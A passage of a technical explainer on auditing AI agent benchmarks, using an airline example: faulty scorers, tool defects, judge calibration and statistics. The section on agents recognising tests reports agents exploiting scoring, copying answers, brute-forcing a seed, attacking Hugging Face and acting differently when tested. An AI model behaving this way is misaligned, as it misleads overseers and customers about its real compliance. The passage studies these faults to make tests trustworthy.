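The records alone do not determine the relations at the third level, so somebody has to define them. Mih reports a trial in which two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of shared test cases, partly because of a condition that neither side had stated. Mih's draft builds on *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another Internet-Draft, which describes the kinds of record an auditor needs. Mih leaves the manifest format and the method for generating test cases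 to a later version.

The procedure can show that records agree with each other, but a harness that wrote all of them could make them agree. Mih's rule that one party may not supply a record assigned to another guards against this when the manifest names several parties. A companion draft, *Agent Accountability Composition* (Mih and colleagues, 2026), accepts a party's own word for its records as a valid baseline and treats registration with an independent transparency service as the goal. The airline's bank should therefore ask who wrote each record as well as whether the set conforms. For R5, the airline can answer with little extra work because the payment provider already keeps its own list of refunds.

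## Testing the tests, the scoring code and the judges

A complete and accurate record still leads to the wrong verdict if the oracle, the code that scores it, is faulty. Suppose a typo makes the airline's check for R5 compare the expected refunds table with itself. Every run passes, including the one in which the customer received $480 instead of $240. Developers usually notice a wrong fail because they look into it, but few people investigate a pass. Chen points out that every test run uses the oracle but no test examines it, and a faulty oracle can't detect its own fault.

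### Controls with a known answer

The tester can run the scoring code on cases where the right verdict is obvious. Chen defines eight checks of this kind, which in the airline's case look like this:

| Check | Required result |
|---|---|
| Score an agent that does nothing, and one that announces a refund without making any write | Both fail |
| Execute the reference solution, meaning the expected tool calls, and score it | Pass |
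| Score the same finished run twice | Same verdict and same database |
| Compare the database before and after scoring | No difference |
| Change a required reply to an equally acceptable form | Still a pass |
| Score the runs in a different order | Same verdicts |
| Make the scoring code crash halfway | An error message and a restored database |
| Inspect the database after the conversation ends | The state the agent left, with no further actions |

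The first four should be run first, since they need no model and catch the crudest faults. The do-nothing agent must be tested on a task that requires a database write, such as cancelling K7P2. If the customer asks to cancel an old inflexible ticket, an agent that does nothing leaves the database as R3 requires, so it would correctly pass the database check.

### Breaking the scoring code on purpose

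Chen deliberately broke the scoring code in seven ways to find out whether the checks detect real faults. One version changed the database without restoring it, another restored it only if no error occurred, and a third lost the agent's recorded actions. The other four depended on the order of the runs, passed everything, ignored the database, or rejected harmless differences in wording.

Chen wrote 21 variants of these faults and tried each on three targets: the retail and airline parts of τ-bench and a small invented domain. In 6 of the 63 combinations, Chen could not show that the broken code behaved differently from the correct code. The checks detected 54 of the other 57 and raised no false alarms on the correct code. All three misses involved the same variant, in which the scoring code suppresses its own error. The check for crashes then finds no crash and records "not applicable",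 so a tester should treat "not applicable" as unresolved. Chen constructed all of these faults, so the detection rate may be lower for faults nobody has thought of.

The checks also catch the real fault that Chen found in τ-bench. The scoring function leaves the expected solution in the database, where Chen's harness reads it. As a result, an agent that said goodbye without writing anything to the database passed the database check.

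Chen corrected the verdicts by replaying the recorded tool calls against a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool results exactly, which is good evidence that it was faithful. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883 out of 4,320. Overall success, which also requires the right information in the agent's replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

The error also changed the ranking because it inflated some agents' scores more than others. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, originally first with 98.0%, dropped to third. Qwen3.7-Plus moved into first with 73.1%, but its margin over second place was too small to be reliable. The airline could have chosen the wrong model based on the original scores.

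Chen attributes the error to the combination of the two programs, because the benchmark's own runner never reads the altered database and so was unaffected. Anyone who connects their own harness to a benchmark should therefore repeat the controls on the combined system.

The method also did not work on a second benchmark, because an outside harness could not reconstruct the correct final state within that benchmark's framework. The airline can avoid this problem in its own tests by making every reference solution executable and storing the state it produces.

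### Tools that do not match their documentation

The reference solution uses the same tools as the agent, so executing it can't reveal a faulty tool. If `cancel_reservation` failed to free the seats on the flight, they would remain occupied in both the expected and the actual database, and the comparison would show no difference.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found this fault in τ²-bench's airline domain. The study tested tools against their documentation. For each tool, the researchers wrote a contract, a list of conditions taken mainly from the text that the agent can read. A program called the tool with arguments that met or violated the conditions and compared the state before and after each call. For one benchmark, the researchers compared the source code with the documentation by hand.

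The 34 state-changing tools examined in four benchmarks had seven confirmed defects, and the scoring code had one confirmed flaw. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the documentation of `refuel_data` states that the phone line must be active, but the check for this had been disabled in the code. The tool therefore added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

The most serious case is MedAgentBench, which simulates a patient records system. Its tool returns a success message for each write without changing any record, and the scoring code counts that message as evidence that the write succeeded. The reported success rate for actions therefore measures whether the agent sent the right request. The benchmark's paper describes this simplification, but the agent never sees that description.

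Bellibatlu and colleagues count a simplification as a defect only if the agent isn't told about it. This is sensible, because the agent can act only on the information it has. They checked all 25 of AgentDojo's state-changing tools and found that at least 5 differed from their documentation. For example, one tool is documented as removing a cancelled event from the calendar, but the event still appears in listings and searches.

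These defects do not necessarily change scores. When the researchers replayed ten reference solutions from τ²-bench, none triggered either defect. They then altered 1,120 telecom solutions to suspend the line before the refuel and reactivate it afterwards. The benchmark gave all 1,120 full marks with the defective tool and failed all of them with the repaired one. The scoring can therefore reward a forbidden write, but this experiment did not measure how often agents make one.

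Researchers planted faults in real tools, and the program detected only 11 of the 44 it could score. For most of the missed faults, a condition covered the fault but no test call revealed it. Seven of the eight original findings came from people reading source code. A developer should still read the airline's `issue_refund` function even if such a program reports that it conforms.

### Correct work marked as failed

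Scoring code can also reject runs that did what the task required. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two language models reviewed 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two groups of people independently checked 104 of these, including every run on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
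|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In one WebArena run, the agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked for. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Among the 104 runs that all four reviewers examined, the share each reviewer considered wrongly scored ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

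The sample contained only failed runs, so reviewing it can reveal false fails but not false passes. In Chen's data, 1,244 runs had wrongly passed and none had wrongly failed, so a review of failed runs would have found no errors. The airline should also review a random sample of passes, because a false pass is the more dangerous mistake in a compliance test.

The best-known audit of this kind has the same limitation. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug report or feature request, with hidden tests that check the agent's solution. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The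 true share for the benchmark could be higher, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 problems, but it is almost certainly below 59.4%. Flawed tests make problems harder to solve, so they are likely to be concentrated among the problems OpenAI selected.

The flaws came in two main forms:

- In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One imported a function named `get_annotation`, although the problem description never mentioned that name.
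- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description had not requested. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.

The airline would make the first mistake if it failed every agent that reads the fare before the customer's record, even though its rules only require both reads to happen before the cancellation. The second mistake is like testing R3 against departed flights before the airline has written that rule.

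Human review did not prevent these flaws, even though three experts examined each candidate problem when OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 problems it could validate on its own computers.

A pass on a flawed test can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not clearly ask for. OpenAI concluded that the model had learned about the software change during training.

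### What automated audits of benchmarks find

Having six engineers review every test is expensive, so *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a program that uses language models for part of the work. BenchGuard gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring code and software environment, and asks it to look for contradictions between them.

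On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, this revealed 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named a different data file than the reference solution used. In another, the instructions required chemical formulas in a text notation, but the scoring code searched for drug names. Several rounds of expert review had missed both defects.

A second test gives a better idea of how much the method misses, because independent experts had already corrected the benchmark. They had revised 17 of 50 biology tasks from BIXBench, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the issues exactly and came close on three more. The best single model identified 13. All five also reported that a reference solution silently dropped two samples from the data, which the experts had not flagged.

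Most of the issues that the models missed or only partly identified depended on the conventions of the field. An expert also has to sort the findings, because the five models produced 383 of them on the 50 tasks, many were duplicates or minor concerns, and the models' confidence ratings are not calibrated. The audit cost less than $15, so the main expense is the expert's time.

The BenchGuard paper does not test the tool on interactive benchmarks like the airline's. A model could still compare R5 with the expected refunds and the scoring code, but it may overlook a fault that appears only when the code runs, such as the altered database in Chen's harness. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that BenchGuard's published list of 14 defect types does not include a tool that reports a write it never made.

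### From the judge's note to the verdict

An LLM judge also needs known-answer controls, and the tester should trace its verdict to the decision it is supposed to influence. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automated checks on a deployed food-ordering agent with a full human review of test conversations. In one batch, the checks caught two of nine recurring problems. In another batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the release check, which decides whether the agent has passed, flagged none of the conversations.

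In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about order confirmations or the contents of the cart. But its form had only three categories: understanding the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization. It filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. The release check did not use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule.

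The form needed categories for confirmations and the cart, and the release check needed to use the scores. A better model would not have solved either problem. The airline can test the whole path by submitting a run in which the agent cancels K7P2 without asking. The judge should flag a breach of R4, and the final verdict should be a fail.

### Calibrating an LLM judge

Even if every flag reaches the verdict, the share of runs that the judge flags is usually not the share that broke a rule. The airline can estimate the true rate in four steps:

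1. People label a sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. The airline calculates the judge's sensitivity, the share of labelled breaches that it flags.
3. It calculates the specificity, the share of compliant runs that the judge passes.
4. The judge reads the full set of runs, and the airline corrects the flagged rate.

The correction follows from the two ways in which a run can be flagged. The judge either catches a real breach or raises a false alarm:

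flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains the same derivation, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the estimator for judges whose error rates are estimated from a labelled sample.

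Suppose people label 50 runs that broke R4 and 100 that complied. The judge flags 25 of the 50 and 2 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 0.50 and its specificity 0.98. It then flags 6% of the full set:

true rate = (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.48 = 8.3%

In 1,000 runs, this means about 83 breaches. The judge catches about 42 of them and wrongly flags about 18 compliant runs, for a total of about 60 flags. With the correction, we can estimate that the judge missed about 41 breaches, but we can't tell which runs they were in.

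At this breach rate, the airline would have to read about 600 ordinary runs to find 50 breaches to label. It can add runs from deliberately broken agents, since sensitivity does not depend on how common breaches are in the sample. But if those breaches are more obvious than real ones, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the corrected breach rate too low.

### When the correction fails

When the labelled sample is small, a few errors by the judge can change the corrected rate considerably. If the judge had wrongly flagged 4 of the 100 compliant runs instead of 2, the specificity would be 0.96 and the corrected rate would fall to 4.3%, nearly halving the estimate. The airline therefore needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

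*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to obtain one with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on randomly redrawn data. In that study, a judge decided whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers redrew the papers 10,000 times and drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. The airline could redraw its conversations in the same way.

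The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags compliant and non-compliant runs equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J². All else being equal, the variance is 23 times as large at J = 0.10 as at J = 0.48. The formula also assumes the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states.

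The corrected rate can be negative. If the airline's judge flagged only 1% of runs, the formula would give −2.1%, because the measured specificity implies a false-alarm rate above 1%. The release check that Zhang and colleagues examined flagged none of the 100 conversations. If a check never flags anything, compliant or not, the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero, and no correction can recover the true rate.

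Reusing old error rates for a new agent is even riskier. Suppose the next version of the airline's agent breaks R4 in 10% of runs instead of 8.3%, but writes more persuasively, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.50 to 0.30. The judge flags 0.30 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 4.8% of runs. Correcting this figure with the old sensitivity gives 5.8%, which makes the worse agent appear to be an improvement.

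Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, and a second judge showed a similar gap. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the estimate ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. An alternative method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. It performed better with weak judges in Fiedler's simulations, but it needs labelled runs from each agent. Whichever method the airline uses, it should label a new sample for every version.

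The airline should also calibrate the judge separately for each requirement. A judge that reliably detects rude replies may still miss cancellations without consent, and a single average would not show this. The judge that passed all 11 of Im's confirmed forbidden writes had a measured sensitivity of zero for them, so its flags could not be used to estimate breaches of R3. For that rule, the airline can rely on the program that compares the database before and after the run, once it has passed its own controls.

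## Agents that recognise a test or exploit its scoring

A check can pass all its controls and still be misleading about whether an agent complies. The agent may earn a pass without meeting the requirement, which researchers call reward hacking or exploiting the scoring. Or it may meet the requirement only because it recognises the test.

Suppose the airline's check for R4 looks for the word "confirmed" anywhere in the conversation before a write. An agent that writes "Confirmed, I will now cancel K7P2" without asking the customer passes, although it broke R4. The airline can fix this check by counting the word only when it appears in a message from the customer.

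Now suppose the check is sound, but every test customer has an email address ending in example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. The agent always asks these customers for confirmation but often doesn't ask customers whose addresses look real. Its test runs comply with R4, so the check correctly passes them, and improving the check would not reveal the problem. The airline needs different tests or evidence from its live service.

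Neither agent has to intend deception. One may write "Confirmed" out of habit, and the other may have learned to be careful in conversations that resemble its training.

### Evidence that an agent exploited the scoring

A high score or a suspicious file access does not prove exploitation. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, look for three kinds of evidence in the stored records of a run. In the airline's case, suppose the tool that searches the policy can also open the folder with the expected database states:

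| Evidence | Question | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Did the test make a shortcut available? | The search tool can open the expected states |
| Use | Did the agent take it? | The agent opens the file for its task and copies the refund amount |
| Effect on the score | Did the run receive credit for the result? | The database check passes the copied refund |

If the agent opens the file but works out the refund from the reservation, the score is still valid. An accidental scoring defect can make a score misleading even when the agent does nothing, as when one benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission.

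An agent can exploit a test without breaking any rule. In Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems, many agents found the papers the problems came from and copied the solutions. Searching for papers is a normal part of research, but the benchmark's score should reflect how well an agent derives the answer itself.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. An LLM judge assessed each suspected shortcut, and a program checked that the passages the judge cited existed. The audit found misleading scores in 331 of 494 passing Frontier Science runs (67.0%). Counting those runs as failures would lower the pass rate across all 960 attempts from 51% to 17%. That adjustment is probably too harsh, because some of the agents might have solved the problem without the paper.

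The rate was similar in AutoLab (24 of 36 traces), but no other benchmark exceeded 21.7%. Five of the samples contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so their rates do not apply to the whole benchmark. Among 53 Frontier Science traces that people had labelled, the judge missed 9 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

To measure how much a shortcut is worth, Shao and colleagues subtract the score without it from the score with it:

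G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

In one task, the agent had to work out from data which variables influence which others. The test's data generator always listed causes before their effects, and using this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, so G = 0.621. In the five cases with a usable comparison, G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. Somebody had already found a shortcut in each of these cases, so they do not indicate how inflated a typical score is.

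Reading logs can also expose problems that nobody was looking for. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used language models to search the logs from four of them. In eight cases, the agent had found the benchmark's answer online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The logs also showed agents using the wrong credit card to book a flight. Web benchmarks typically score such a run zero, the same as a run in which the agent declines to answer, although the two outcomes are very different for the customer.

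An agent in τ-bench's official repository came with worked examples for the model to imitate, and some of them were airline tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after running the agent, and excluded its results. The model did not cause the leak, but the leak made its score worthless as a measure of how it would handle new customers.

### How to count an exploited pass

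A test result can depend heavily on how the tester counts the exploited passes it finds. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

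| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

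The airline's decision is easier because it wants to know whether the agent complied, not what it could have done. If the agent wrote "Confirmed" itself, it broke R4 and the run fails. If it copied the expected refund from a file, the database is right, but the run does not show whether the agent can calculate a refund for a real customer. The airline should mark that requirement "unknown" and keep the run in the total, like any other unknown run.

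Agents may also look outside the test for information about its scoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The investigators inferred this from a very large set of transcripts, which they read mostly with the help of AI agents they describe as often unreliable. If the investigators are right, hiding the expected answers does not remove the incentive to leave the test environment, so the environment has to be secure.

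### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers can measure it by asking the model whether it is being tested, or by counting how often it mentions a test unprompted.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and directly asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. The models' ROC-AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, so they may overestimate how often it thinks about tests while serving a customer.

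Spontaneous mentions of being tested can increase during training. Li and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 developed "metagaming" reasoning, a form of evaluation awareness, from training aimed only at its capabilities. They also report that Anthropic found mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for the later Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. These rates come from different tests, so they do not establish that the later model recognises tests less often.

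A fall in mentions can even coincide with better recognition. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute:

| Model | Recognised the test when asked afterwards | Mentioned it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

A tester who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

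Donnelly and colleagues then examined whether a model's internal activity reveals awareness of being tested that its words do not. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. Using the sign as a label for each answer, they tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none predicted the sign reliably. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, but in at most 0.2% of runs on two sets of agent tasks, so the result may not carry over to agents that use tools, such as the airline's.

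### Whether recognition changes behaviour

An agent can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the evidence that recognition affects behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%.

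Telling a model about the test can have a larger effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence telling them that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all the models and made them mention evaluation more often. This shows that models can adjust their behaviour to a test, although ordinary test prompts don't include such a sentence.

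The change may affect only the form of the answer. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. On a code-repair task, exam-like wording made the model more likely to put its answer in the required format, but the repairs were no better. Across the tasks, exam-like wording also led the model to write hundreds of extra characters of reasoning and to add text more often when the prompt asked for the answer alone. The study tested one small model without tools. A similar effect in the airline's agent would produce correctly formatted handover forms with wrong refund amounts.

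According to *The Evaluation Differential*, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that training models against scheming reduced their covert behaviour in tests but also made them more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore depend on the models recognising the test.

An agent does not seem to need to recognise a test to exploit it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models exploited flaws in their tasks but very rarely mentioned a test. They may have recognised one without saying so, but an agent can also take a shortcut simply because it leads to the goal it was given.

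The airline can run the same case with an email address at example.com and with one that looks real, changing only the address, and compare how often its agent skips the confirmation. A difference is evidence that the address matters. If there is no difference, the agent may still be using another clue present in both versions, such as a customer who always answers within a second.

### What each remedy leaves open

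The airline should store the expected states and the scoring code where none of the agent's tools can read or change them, which is the most direct protection against exploitation. But an agent can exploit a test without access to its files. In one experiment by Shao and colleagues, an agent tried about 200,000 starting values for a random-number generator until it could predict the test's choices. Isolation also doesn't fix a check that accepts the agent's own "Confirmed", or prevent an agent from recognising test customers.

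New cases prevent the agent from relying on answers it found online or saw during training. The airline can change names, fares and booking times for each round of tests, and never publish some of the cases. But Shao and colleagues warn that new tasks can contain the same shortcut as the old ones. New reservations do not help if the agent can still use the search tool to open the folder with the expected states. They may also look just as artificial to the agent as the old ones.

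The airline can make its tests harder to recognise by making the tasks more plausible. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, open-weight models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. A perfect copy of the booking system would therefore not make up for an implausible task, such as a customer cancelling and rebooking the same flight four times. The airline can measure its progress as Li and colleagues did, by asking a model to tell test conversations from live ones. A score near 0.5 means that this model found no usable difference, but a newer model might find one.

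Comparing tests with the live service addresses the problem more directly, because the airline cares about what happens in live use. The program that checks R3.1 can run on both databases. The comparison is fair only if the cases are similar, since an agent that rarely meets insistent customers will make fewer forbidden writes whether or not it recognises tests. Both sets of conversations must also come from the same agent. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like real-use transcripts seemed. Even a fair comparison finds breaches in the live service only after they have affected real customers.

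Reading traces exposes shortcuts that a score hides, provided the record is complete, which may require an independent ledger. It is much less effective at detecting when an agent recognises a test without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a certain notation more often in tests than in deployment. When they removed every detected mention of evaluation from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7.0% between the two settings remained. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3%.

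Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning traces could make them even less useful. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, because such training pressures a model to hide its intentions. METR also says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection.

An agent that frequently mentions being tested is also a reason for caution. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned evaluation too often for the results to be reliable. If the airline's agent often remarks that a customer looks invented, its passes on R4 are evidence of how it treats invented customers. The airline should record the agent's compliance with R4 for real customers as "unknown" until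 it has checked live conversations.

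## Deciding how many runs are enough and reporting the verdict

An agent that asks for confirmation in one conversation may skip it in the next. If the airline's agent breaks R4 in 10% of cancellations, it will still pass a single test run 90% of the time and ten in a row 35% of the time.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how consistently Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, refused or answered each prompt across 20 combinations of random seed and sampling settings. A single response agreed with the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of prompts, so testing each prompt once would have misclassified about 7.5% of them. Current models will have different rates, but a single run can still misclassify a prompt.

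### The chance that every run passes

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that k independent runs of a task all pass. If each run passes with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that complies in 99% of conversations has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a breach. Pass@k looks similar, but it is the chance that at least one of k runs passes. It suits a programmer who can keep the best of several attempts, but not the airline, which cannot choose among cancellations after making them.

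If c of n runs of a task passed, the tester can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only passes:

pass^k ≈ (c choose k) / (n choose k)

If an agent passes 18 of 20 runs, the estimated chance that five runs all pass is 8,568 / 15,504 = 55%. Raising the observed pass rate to the fifth power gives 59%. According to Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average.

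For several tasks, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates pass^k for each task and then averages the results. The order matters because agents with the same average pass rate can differ in pass^k. Suppose one agent always fails the same 10 of 100 tasks and always passes the rest, while another fails each task 10% of the time. Both have a pass rate of 90%, but pass^5 is 90% for the first agent and 59% for the second. The first agent is also easier to repair because its developers know which tasks to investigate.

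Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and checked the final state of the database:

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average but by 30 points when every run has to pass. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of passing each run on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks, so it must be very dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so it would look excellent if a tester reported only its best attempt on each task.

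An agent can also fail consistently. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for airline agents, one agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for consistent outcomes, while another with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50.

### What a clean set of runs allows

A busy airline handles so many conversations that pass^k is close to zero for any agent that ever breaks a rule. A more useful measure is how high the breach rate could be if the test found no breach.

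Let p be the true share of runs in which the agent breaks a requirement. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

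p ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | Highest breach rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

If 10,000 customers a year ask the airline to cancel ineligible tickets, a breach rate of 1% means 100 forbidden cancellations. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would find at least one breach at least 95% of the time.

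This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies to the failure rate of an LLM judge. The general bound also covers tests that found breaches. One breach in 300 runs gives an upper bound of 1.6%, and two give 2.1%.

The airline can easily understate the bound. If only 40 of 300 test customers hold an old inflexible ticket, n is 40 for R3.1 and the bound is about 7%. The airline also has to count every attempt. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs has only a 5% chance of producing 300 clean ones. If the airline discards each failed set and reruns the same agent, the chance of at least one clean set in ten attempts is about 40%.

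Testing several rules also increases the chance that at least one bound is wrong. If the airline wants to be 95% confident in all six bounds together, it can divide the permitted 5% error by six. Each bound then becomes 4.8/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs of each rule. An imperfect judge raises the bound too. If the judge catches only half of the breaches, 300 runs without a flag are consistent with a true breach rate of up to about 2% for one rule considered alone.

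This method cannot rule out very rare breaches. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any fixed testing budget, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. However, the airline can verify some rules without running conversations. If `cancel_reservation` itself rejects ineligible tickets, a few ordinary software tests of that function are stronger evidence than 30,000 conversations with the agent.

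### Repeating the same task

The bound assumes independent runs. Two runs of the same task are usually not independent, because a task that confuses the agent once will probably confuse it again. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average pass rate as

variance = q/(NM) + v/M

Here q is the average variance between runs of the same task, and v is the variance between the tasks' true pass rates. More runs of the same tasks reduce only the first term.

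The correlation between two runs of the same task is ρ = v/(q + v). Substituting this into the formula shows how many independent runs the NM runs are worth:

effective runs = NM / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Suppose the airline runs 50 tasks six times each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5. The 300 runs are then worth 300 / (1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 86 independent ones, so if no run has a breach, the true breach rate could still be up to about 3.5%, instead of 1%.

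| Correlation within a task | Effective runs, out of 300 | Highest breach rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | About 1% |
| 0.2 | 150 | About 2% |
| 0.5 | 86 | About 3.5% |
| 1 | 50 | About 6% |

In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task, Milletarì and Kundu calculated a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, understating the error by a factor of about 2.9.

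The airline cannot estimate the correlation needed for this correction from a test with no breaches. When every run passes, the estimated variance is zero, but the true breach rate may not be. The airline can take the correlation from an earlier version that did break the rule, or assume the worst case of 1 and count tasks instead of runs. Dividing the number of runs by a single number is also only an approximation when breaches are very rare.

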